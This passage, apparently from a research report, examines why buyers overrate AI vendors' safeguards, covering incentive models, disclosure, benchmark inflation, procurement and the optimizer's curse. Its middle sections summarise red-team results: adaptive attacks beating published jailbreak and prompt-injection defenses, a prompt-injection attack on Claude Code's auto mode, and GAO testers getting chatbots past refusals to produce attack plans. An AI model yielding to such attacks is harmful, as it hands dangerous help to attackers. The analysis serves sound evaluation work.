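The table also makes combining the reforms look more important than it is. An audit level of 0.419 is enough to eliminate harm no matter how locked in the buyer is, so easier switching contributes nothing in the bottom row. The audit level in that row is also very high. Together with the ordinary chance of detection, it exposes the vendor to 1.18 times the full penalty, more than the vendor would face if it were certain to be caught. Burnat and Davidson allow this by treating exposure as an index instead of a probability.

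### Four levers

Burnat and Davidson consider four ways to make the vendor mitigate more.

- Audit rights raise Δ. The auditor has to be independent and able to get access without the vendor's permission, and a regulator has to act on the findings. More documentation that the vendor itself controls would mainly affect t. A ceremonial audit of the kind Michael Power described would add almost nothing to Δ.
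- Portability lowers s, for instance through compatible interfaces and data that customers can take with them. It works only by making monitoring worthwhile, so it helps most when the buyer has a lot to lose and knows how to monitor. It also has a cost, since the buyer spends more on monitoring.
- Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's openness. Its value depends on how many incidents reach the regulator in a usable form and what happens next. In the high lock-in example, if 30% of incidents got through and each exposed the vendor to the standard penalty, expected harm would fall from 0.37 to about 0.10. A reporting law that companies mostly ignore would do very little.
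- Liability for outcomes makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence about its conduct. Burnat and Davidson present this as a theoretical benchmark, since real claimants usually have to prove things such as a defect and what it caused.

The model doesn't really support the paper's claim that audit rights are the strongest single lever. Audit rights, incident reporting and liability each add to the penalties the vendor expects, and an increase of a given size has the same effect whichever lever it comes from. Which one is strongest in practice depends on how large a penalty each makes credible, which the model takes as given.

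Raising the required level of auditability, t̄, would also work. In the example, increasing it from 0.2 to about 0.92 eliminates harm without any independent audit, provided the sale is still worth making. This works because the model assumes that the required auditability helps people find evidence. If the required documents don't help anyone find evidence (α = 0), requiring more of them has no effect. So the model doesn't show that paperwork is useless, and a buyer should ask whether a given document would help anyone discover a failure.

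The example is also optimistic about the buyer's motives, because it sets κ at 1, meaning that the buyer feels all of the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. With a lower κ, the buyer monitors less and portability achieves less.

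### Weak safeguards without deception

The buyer in this model sees the vendor's mitigation and knows the underlying risk, so the vendor deceives nobody. In the high lock-in case, the buyer correctly expects harm of 0.37 and adopts the product anyway. Burnat and Davidson therefore explain how a vendor can have good paperwork and a weak safeguard, but not how anyone comes to believe that the safeguard is strong.

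Their model also has only one vendor, and competition changes the incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies running chatbots. The firms bear the costs when the chatbot gives bad advice. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may still invest too little, even if its customers fully understand the product, because it must bargain over its fee and receives only part of the benefit its safety work creates. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

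### Adding a mistaken belief

The model produces inflated confidence only if buyers can't see how much mitigation a vendor has done and also read the visible signs too generously. A shrewd buyer who can't see the mitigation but knows the vendor's costs and the likely penalties can estimate it, and won't be impressed by a certificate that every vendor in that position would obtain.

Burnat and Davidson don't analyze a buyer who is too generous, but their equations can be adapted to include one. Suppose this buyer takes the certificate to mean that the vendor has eliminated the risk, and so doesn't monitor at all. With no independent audit and the same numbers as before, the results are:

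| Buyer | Harm the buyer expects under high lock-in | Actual harm under high lock-in | Actual harm with easier switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the mitigation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Can't see it but works it out correctly | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Takes the certificate as proof of full mitigation | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The overconfident buyer gets the worst safeguard. This buyer doesn't check, so the vendor has less to fear and does less. Making it easier to switch vendors doesn't help, because a buyer who sees no problem has no reason to look for evidence or leave. An independent audit at the 0.419 level would still eliminate the harm. The buyer's belief would then be true, but the buyer would have no better grounds for it than before.

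*An Economic Study of the Effect of Android Platform Fragmentation* (2017) similarly finds that, in its model, phone manufacturers don't invest in security when their customers are naive. It also cites evidence that people tend to overlook unadvertised product features.

### Silence and exaggeration

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines the term narrowly, as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. One example is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater systems when only 3 of its 26 ships had them. An AI vendor could similarly publish its filter's results in English and leave out the languages in which the filter did badly.

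In Lyon and Maxwell's model, buyers can't safely assume the worst when a vendor leaves something out, because the vendor may have no information to give.

Suppose that half of 1,000 vendors have filters that would stop a patient attacker, and that 60% of vendors, chosen at random, have tested for this. The 300 with good results publish them, and the 300 with bad results keep quiet. The 400 that never ran the test also have nothing to publish, though 200 of them have good filters. A shrewd buyer should put the chance that a silent vendor has a good filter at 200 in 700, or about 29%. That is too high for the vendors hiding bad results and too low for the untested ones, but it is right on average. A buyer who ignores the silence still assumes 50% and is overconfident about silent vendors as a group.

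Selective disclosure can mislead shrewd buyers about a particular vendor, but it makes buyers overconfident about vendors in general only if they fail to allow for what vendors leave out.

Some buyers also take claims too literally. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) presents a model in which naive listeners lead to inflated language and biased decisions. If some customers believe everything in a brochure, a vendor gains by calling a decent filter "industry-leading". Experienced customers learn to discount such phrases and may then discount a modest, accurate description too, which gives even an honest vendor a reason to exaggerate once its rivals do.

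Punishing vendors for one-sided claims could also discourage disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell find that activists who punish greenwash deter it but also lead some companies, including some with good records, to disclose less. If buyers of AI products treat silence as neutral, vendors with bad test results can avoid punishment by publishing nothing, and those buyers will be no better informed than before.

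## How well do vendors' safety numbers survive independent tests?

Vendors have a strong incentive to publish good test results, and even accurate results can make buyers overconfident. A claim like "blocks 99% of attacks" means little until a buyer knows which attacks the testers used, how many tries each attacker got and which version of the product they attacked.

### What a 99% block rate can hide

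Suppose a vendor tests its filter on 10,000 harmful prompts, and the filter blocks 9,900. The invented figures below show how that score might arise.

| Type of prompt | Number tested | Number blocked | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 9,000 | 8,995 | 99.9% |
| Jailbreaks already in circulation | 900 | 870 | 96.7% |
| New jailbreaks written to beat this filter | 100 | 35 | 35.0% |

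The 99% score depends heavily on the mix of prompts the vendor chose. If the vendor had used equal numbers of each type of prompt, the same filter would have scored 77%.

A failure rate per prompt is also different from a failure rate per attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than that, and one who keeps repeating a failed trick will do worse.

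Some claims have no denominator, such as "our filter stopped 11,000 attacks last month". A product might receive a million requests a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. If its filter catches 990 of the attacks and mistakenly blocks 1% of the ordinary requests, it blocks 10,980 requests in total, but only 9% of them are attacks. A filter that mistakenly blocked more ordinary requests would have a higher total.

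Scores on public test sets can also mislead, because developers may train on the test material. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, pointed out in 2024 that test questions can leak into the data developers use to train their models. Similarly, if a developer trains its safety filter on the jailbreaks in a well-known collection, the filter will probably do well on that collection, but its score will be a poor guide to how it handles anything else.

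The largest gaps between claimed and retested performance come from adaptive tests, in which the tester adjusts the attack to the safeguard, as a determined adversary would. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' creators had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

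This is one of the most direct comparisons of claims with retests, but most of the 12 defenses were research prototypes rather than commercial products, and the attackers were experts with plenty of time and computing power. The original figures might be closer to the truth for a buyer who mainly worries about casual misuse. Still, a buyer could not have told from a near-zero attack success rate that a skilled attacker would usually succeed.

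### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published an unusually good safety number for Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, the agent can carry out many actions without asking the user to approve each one, so a failure of the remaining safeguards matters more.

Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the agent against prompt injection. According to Anthropic's summary, which Willison quotes, the firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, on the versions publicly available on July 17. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

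Zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. Let p be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. A common convention is to find the value of p at which a result this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.4%

When no attack succeeds in a test, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the true success rate, which here is about 1 in 240. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with one of about 1 in 240. At that higher rate, an attacker who planted instructions where 240 agents would read them could expect one success.

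However, the ten runs of each scenario were probably not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the repeats added no information, Trajectory Labs effectively ran 72 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 4%.

The right figure is probably in between. Statisticians often adjust for repeated runs by dividing the number of runs by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ measures how alike the ten runs of a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. This test provides no estimate of the true ρ because every run ended the same way.

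Both bounds also apply only if future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios, so neither covers kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs did not try.

On August 26, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, published the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. It reports an attack that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. A variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautioned that these were small samples and not a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

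Five runs are still enough to show the attack was unlike the average scenario in the commissioned test. If its true success rate had been 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would have been less than one in a million, and at 4%, about 1 in 1,600.

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how the agent coped with a range of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that worked. The commissioned test is useful for comparing two coding agents. Someone deciding whether to run the agent unattended on a computer full of customer records should give more weight to Rehberger's result, because a real attacker would also pick the attack that works.

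The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was working as designed. If so, buyers need to know what auto mode is designed to stop at least as much as they need to know its score.

Confidence already exceeded the evidence before Rehberger published. Willison also quotes a remark on Twitter that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'", his name for an agent that can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out. The remark was partly a joke, but it presented a result about 72 scenarios as the defeat of a whole class of danger.

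Anthropic's funding of the test does not make the result wrong, and keeping the scenarios from Anthropic was a strength. The greater danger with commissioned tests is that a vendor can publish only its best results. A safeguard that fails in 2% of scenarios has a 23% chance of getting through 72 of them without a failure. A vendor that commissioned five such tests and published only the best would have a 74% chance of being able to report zero failures. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a buyer can rule it out only if the vendor promises, before testing starts, to publish whatever the testers find.

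### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how its staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning an attack. GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). One scenario was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

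All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO's staff got past them each time with common techniques.

A model's safety record can depend on whether prompts or attackers are counted, as one company's response to GAO shows. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO official Kevin Walsh describes a discussion with the company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Company representatives said that the model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and suggested something less harmful in response to a third. That is close to a perfect record if each prompt is counted separately, but a complete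 failure if attackers are counted, because GAO got what it wanted.

GAO ran only four tests, one on each platform, which is too few to show how often such attempts succeed. Even if they were a random sample of determined attempts, four successes out of four would rule out only success rates below about 47%. The tests also can't show which company has the best safeguards, because GAO used different scenarios across the platforms and identified them in the results by letter instead of name. Anthropic objected to comparing the models at all.

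It is also unclear how much the AI added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that saving would require a comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI. GAO also warns that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a novice might take much longer or give up.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. That may well be true, but the tests cannot confirm it. Independent tests of fast-changing products are often out of date by the time anyone reads them, so vendors can easily dismiss bad results, and buyers struggle to know whether good results still apply.

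The findings should not have surprised anyone who had read the experts' more careful statements. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that any one of them can be defeated. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Those with the most reason to change their minds had heard that a chatbot "has safeguards" and concluded that it could not help plan an attack.

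### Which product did the testers test?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of what AI products were telling voters. Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. By late October they had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

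The results depend on which answers and errors one counts. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter into, say, missing a deadline. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. A critic could accurately quote the first figure and a vendor the last. Error rates also varied widely between products. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

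NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results from the ordinary web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

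Anthropic's explanation was reasonable in principle, because a website's chatbot can have instructions, search tools and warnings that the underlying model lacks. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* had earlier found that Claude gave different answers through the developer interface and the chatbot. But the nonprofit's check of the web version in the election test is evidence that the interface was not the main cause there. The strength of that evidence depends on how many questions the researchers repeated and what they counted as comparable.

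Another test found serious problems with chatbots' election answers. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to state which congressional district the address was in. OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted partnerships that were supposed to give their chatbots reliable election information.

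If safeguards do differ between the two versions, then for some buyers the developer interface was the right one to test. A county election office that builds its own assistant will usually connect to the model through that interface. It would be a mistake for the office to rely on good results from the public chatbot, because those results would depend on safeguards that its own assistant doesn't have.

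### Scores that mostly measure general ability

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to compare models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked whether these benchmarks measured anything other than a model's general capability. They collected many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and combined them into a single capability score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

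Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. These included a widely used test of truthfulness and a test of whether models could recognize ethical behavior. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work and announce a safety improvement. The researchers called this safetywashing, although it doesn't require any intent to mislead.

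A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful. If a more capable model tells users fewer falsehoods, they are better off whatever the reason. But a better score is not evidence of the developer's safety efforts, and it doesn't show that other dangers have shrunk. In tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models were generally more hazardous.

Resistance to jailbreaks did not correlate closely with capability, so by this measure the benchmarks most relevant to safeguards were fairly good. But Nasr and colleagues later showed that these benchmarks are also the most likely to mislead when they use a fixed set of attacks.

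The models Ren and colleagues studied are now well out of date, so the exact correlations have probably changed. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) later found wider problems with how people build benchmarks. Of the 445 language model benchmarks it reviewed, only about one in six came with statistical tests for comparing models. Without such a test, a buyer can't easily tell whether a model that scores 91% is safer than one that scores 89% or whether the gap is due to chance.

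### From test results to a claim of safety

A sound test still needs an argument connecting its result to the conclusion that a model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized the companies' arguments in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had tested their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and reported that the models were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman objected that the models often did well on these tests, that the companies usually did not explain why the results were reassuring, and that they had not tried hard enough to bring out everything their models could do.

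Suppose a model outscores most specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its developer concludes that the model would be little help to a terrorist. The developer could be right, since building a weapon takes hands-on skill that a written test doesn't measure. But if the developer never said what score would have worried it, a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed its conclusion.

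By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. This meant they could no longer argue that the models were safe because they lacked the ability to help extremists. They now had to argue that their safeguards would stop extremists from getting that help, and that their security would stop anyone from stealing a model and running it without safeguards.

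This made the safeguards' failure rates much more important, because filter failures that would matter little on a harmless model could contribute to a catastrophe on a dangerous one. A developer making the new argument also has to show that the filter is switched on for every customer, which testing the filter alone can't establish.

Stein-Perlman's judgment of the new claims varied widely by company. Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI had reported using "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they performed. Stein-Perlman was more skeptical about security. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organized criminals, but its standard excluded many of its insiders,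 a change it had made shortly before the standard took effect.

The companies have a reasonable defense on several points. A detailed account of what a model can contribute to a biological weapon might help someone build one, and a full description of a filter might help people get around it. Anthropic and OpenAI also introduced their stronger safeguards before they were certain their models needed them, which a company determined to see only good news would be unlikely to do. And a company that publishes detailed evidence gives critics more to find fault with than one that publishes a paragraph.

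The need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding everything, though. A company can state in advance what result would change its decision without revealing anything dangerous. It can also show the hazardous details to an outside expert and let that expert publish a verdict.

### How companies write about safety

Most people never open a technical report. They form their impression of a company's safeguards from its blog posts and help pages. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 such documents, collected by July 2025. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "safety", "trust" and "harm", and took 25 relevant results from each site. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language builds authority and what it leaves out.

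De and colleagues found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and society, but left it unclear who would answer for any harm. The companies also presented safety as a continuing process of testing, monitoring and improvement. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that stressing how unpredictable AI is lets the companies excuse failures.

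OpenAI's statement is also true, and a company that promised to foresee every misuse would deserve much harsher criticism. But no test result can count against a promise to keep improving, because if testers defeat a filter, the company can call the defeat part of the process. A buyer can hold a company to a claim such as "fewer than 1% of these attacks succeed", but "we continually test and improve our safeguards" only describes an activity.

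Comparisons with other industries can add to the reassurance. Anthropic sensibly argued that AI needs testing comparable to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft, but a casual reader could easily conclude that AI is already tested this way. Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before their planes can carry passengers, whereas the AI companies in the study had largely set their own standards.

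De and colleagues did not ask readers what they believed, so their study can't show that this language makes anyone overconfident. They also did not compare the documents with those from other industries, such as drug companies, which may write about safety similarly. Only 9 of the 75 documents were help pages or research documents; the rest were company updates and opinion pieces. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies introduce their safety work to the public than about how they report test results.

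## What do buyers learn about safeguards during procurement?

A buyer has the most leverage over a vendor before signing the contract, when it can still demand evidence or choose another vendor. What it learns about safeguards depends on whether anyone asks, whether the vendor answers, and whether anyone on the buyer's side can judge the answer. The most detailed evidence comes from local governments in the United States.

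### From request to signature

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). These cities buy AI under the same rules they use for pencils and school buses. In a full purchase, a city describes what it needs in a request for proposals, and vendors submit detailed bids. In one city, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. A city and its chosen vendor then agree on a contract, usually starting from a lawyer's template, and in some cities the council has to approve it.

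Buyers can easily neglect to ask about safety during procurement. In many cities the IT department did the only review that covered AI, and it typically looked at security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. Reviewers of ordinary software rarely ask whether it works, because they assume the programmers made it do what it should. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might make things up, and said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Vendors often didn't volunteer information about such problems.

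When cities did ask, many vendors refused to answer, often saying the information was proprietary. Some would not say how accurate their product was for different demographic groups. Others answered, but nobody at the city could interpret the answer. One privacy specialist said their department asked vendors for a standard measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, but didn't know what counted as a good result.

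Cities often had to sign a contract before they could try anything behind the vendor's paywall. When problems appeared, employees in several cities regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Buyers also have a reason to prefer criteria they can defend in writing. When NHS networks in England bought AI for reading chest scans, every network received queries from suppliers, including complaints from losing bidders and legal challenges, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. An official who expects a challenge may feel safer relying on a scorecard than on an engineer's hunch that a filter is weak.

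Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a formal competition. Employees buy cheap tools with a government card, sign up for free ones, accept donations or reuse another government's contract. Cities set cost thresholds to focus scrutiny on the riskiest purchases, which assumes that risk rises with price. But free tools can also be risky. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Vendors also add AI features to software that cities already have.

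Procurement sometimes works well. A drone vendor told one city where its system was inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to keep the drones out of those places. In another city, which required an AI review for every purchase, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance information proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere lacked the power to reject vendors, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had failed to meet city standards.

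### What vendors write when a city asks

In 2023, US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to help one another govern AI, and it now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector, and collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two of the researchers, both with expertise in evaluating AI, scored the FactSheet answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means a substantive answer.

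Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods".

Twenty-one of the 39 vendors gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a metric, such as accuracy. Other vendors gave numbers, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which would have let a buyer compare two products on the same questions.

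Some vendors answered the question about performance with a business benefit. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a buyer but does not measure the reports' accuracy. Answers about safeguards could be just as uninformative. One vendor said that it managed bias "by a mandatory human review process". To judge that safeguard, a buyer would need to know who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system.

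### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared legal trouble and competitors. Public-records laws let outsiders request much of what a company sends to a government, so one vendor worried that its answers could go "right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". The coalition also keeps a public, searchable registry of completed FactSheets. Vendors treat it as a marketplace, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, so they have little reason to list their products' weaknesses there.

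Some vendors didn't know the answers. Many build their products on a large developer's model, and the developer doesn't tell them what data it used.

These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. A vendor can measure how often its own product makes mistakes without knowing how the underlying model was trained, and an error rate gives a competitor little help in copying the product. The FactSheets don't show whether vendors that left out their results hadn't run a test, disliked the outcome or feared that a customer would hold them to the number.

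The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete, not that it is accurate or technically sound. This is probably because judging the answers would take specialists, test data and agreement on what error rate is acceptable. Johnson and colleagues found that reform groups had deliberately left such thresholds to each city, since cities differ in how much risk they will accept. Strict grading might also drive away vendors, whose participation is voluntary. But a buyer who finds a product in the registry could easily take its complete FactSheet to mean that the coalition has approved the product.

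### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet is useful mainly as the start of a conversation, because even a vague answer shows the buyer what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that the conditions in which its product performs poorly "totally depend on the use case". A city could reply by describing its own use and asking for results from a similar one. The researchers don't conclude that FactSheets have failed or that vendors act in bad faith. A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor had made an honest, imperfect attempt at the form because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments combine FactSheets with independent audits, pilots and tests.

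This defense of the FactSheet works for a city that knows what to ask next and can decline to buy. Many of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed didn't know what to ask and couldn't decline. Agencies often use SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates as shortcuts, although these mostly cover a company's general practices, not how its AI behaves. An employee who buys a tool with a government card may not talk to the vendor at all.

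The FactSheet study measured what vendors disclosed, not what buyers believed after reading it, so it can't show that FactSheets make anyone overconfident. An empty box might make a buyer more suspicious, although a vendor that gives no results doesn't stand out when more than half of vendors give none. The sample came from vendors that had chosen to take part in a transparency project, and others may well disclose less. A low score isn't evidence of a weak product, since a vendor with an excellent filter can fill in a form badly.

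### Why the winning score is usually too high

Better disclosure would not entirely solve the problem. Even if every vendor reported an honest test result, a buyer who chose the product with the best score would tend to overestimate it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

Suppose five products each block exactly 90% of bad requests. An honest test of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two thirds of scores fall between 86% and 94%. This is roughly the error of a test with 56 prompts. The buyer picks the highest score. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner's average score is

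90 + (1.163 × 4) ≈ 94.7%.

If a buyer compares five products that each block 90% of bad requests and picks the one with the highest test score, about 95%, the buyer will expect about 5% of bad requests to get through, but 10% will. The buyer would have been just as wrong if any of the other four had scored highest, because the error comes from picking the top score.

The winning score overstates a product's performance more when more products compete. It averages 92.3% with two products and 96.2% with ten. Longer tests would greatly reduce this error. With 1,000 prompts per product instead of 56, the winner of five would score only about 1.1 points too high.

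Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers products of different quality too. Call the product with the highest score the winner, and the product that truly blocks the most requests the best. Then

winner's score − winner's true rate ≥ winner's score − best product's true rate ≥ best product's score − best product's true rate.

The winning product scores at least as high as the best product, meaning the one with the highest true rate, and its own true rate is no higher. The difference between score and true rate is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the best product. If the tests are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best product, so it must average zero or more for the winner. Buyers who take winning scores at face value will on average be disappointed or, at best, get what they expected.

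The disappointment is smaller when the products really differ. If three products truly block 86%, 90% and 94% of bad requests, a buyer who chooses the top score will pick the best product 73% of the time, and the winning score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. These figures use Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because their original paper put the disappointment at less than half that size. Choosing the product with the top score is still sensible, but it is a mistake to treat that score as the product's true block rate.

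Giving every product the same test also helps. If the prompts are too easy, all the scores rise together and no product wins because of it. The scores may still be too high, but choosing between them adds less error. Buyers lose this benefit when vendors test on their own private data. Johnson and colleagues report that the public sector has no standard test sets for its uses of AI.

A buyer can correct the error by retesting the winner on new prompts and using only the second score. For buyers who don't retest, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines the score with what the buyer already knows about such products. For example, a buyer might know that similar products block 90% of bad requests on average, and that their true rates vary about as much as a single product's score varies from test to test. A score of 96% should then count as about 93%, halfway back to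 the average. If the buyer knows that the products hardly differ, it should ignore most of the gap between their scores.

In many real purchases, the winning safeguard's score is probably inflated less than in the five-product example, because buyers also consider other factors, such as price and service. If the block rate were one of four equally important and equally noisy criteria, and the five products were truly equal on all of them, the winner's block rate would be about 2.3 points too high instead of 4.7. Buyers who have no test scores face the same problem if they choose the vendor that gave the most impressive demonstration, because they will tend to choose one whose demonstration went unusually well.

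### What a buyer can check or change after signing

Once a product is in use, the buyer can see how it performs on real cases, but the vendors in the study by Johnson and colleagues often provided no evaluations after deployment. One city had to devise its own measures of whether its gunshot detection system was still effective because the vendor offered neither results nor advice. Some employees welcomed this work, partly because it protected them from selective reporting by the vendor. Many others thought monitoring was the vendor's job, which means that nobody does it if the vendor disagrees.

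A buyer that finds a problem may not be able to fix it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied software that predicts which new college students are likely to drop out, so that advisors can contact them. A college that buys such software usually can't alter the model and can only adjust its predictions, for instance by applying a different cutoff to different groups of students. These adjustments are safeguards against unfair treatment, and McConvey and colleagues tested six using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, Canada. They had no access to the vendor's model, so they built a replica from the college's data and barred themselves from changing it.

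One adjustment was supposed to make the software equally good at recognizing the men and the women who would finish their programs. It cut the gap between them from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, which would look like a success on a dashboard, but it did so by predicting that nearly everyone would finish. Among students who did not finish, the share wrongly labeled as on track rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men, and advisors would not have contacted any of these mislabeled students.

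Another adjustment gave each group almost the same rate of favorable predictions, but it flagged about half of all students for help, and advisors could handle at most about a quarter. Two others treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged and favored them, even though the software already rated them more highly than Canadian students.

McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on the dashboard converge while the errors that affect students persist or get worse, which can happen without anyone intending it. An administrator who sees the gap close gains a reason to trust the system just as it starts to miss more struggling students, though the researchers did not survey administrators to see whether their trust increases.

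The exact numbers may not apply to the vendor's system, because the researchers could not check whether their replica made the same predictions. Part of the problem also came from how they set up the methods. When they defined the disadvantaged group as the one with fewer favorable predictions, one of the two misdirected methods narrowed the gap between international and Canadian students from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it missed more struggling Canadian students. The other method no longer changed any predictions.

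The college can also do more than the word "theatre" suggests. It knows which students eventually finished, so it can count the struggling students the software missed and add that number to the dashboard. A company that can adjust the sensitivity of a vendor's content filter, but not retrain it, should likewise track both the harmful requests that the filter misses and the legitimate ones it blocks, although missed requests are harder to count than dropouts.

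A contract can give the buyer the right to audit the model or include a warranty about how it will perform. McConvey and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that audit rights often achieve little because the technology is complex and vendors don't cooperate fully. Switching to another vendor may cost more than putting up with the problem.

### What private buyers check

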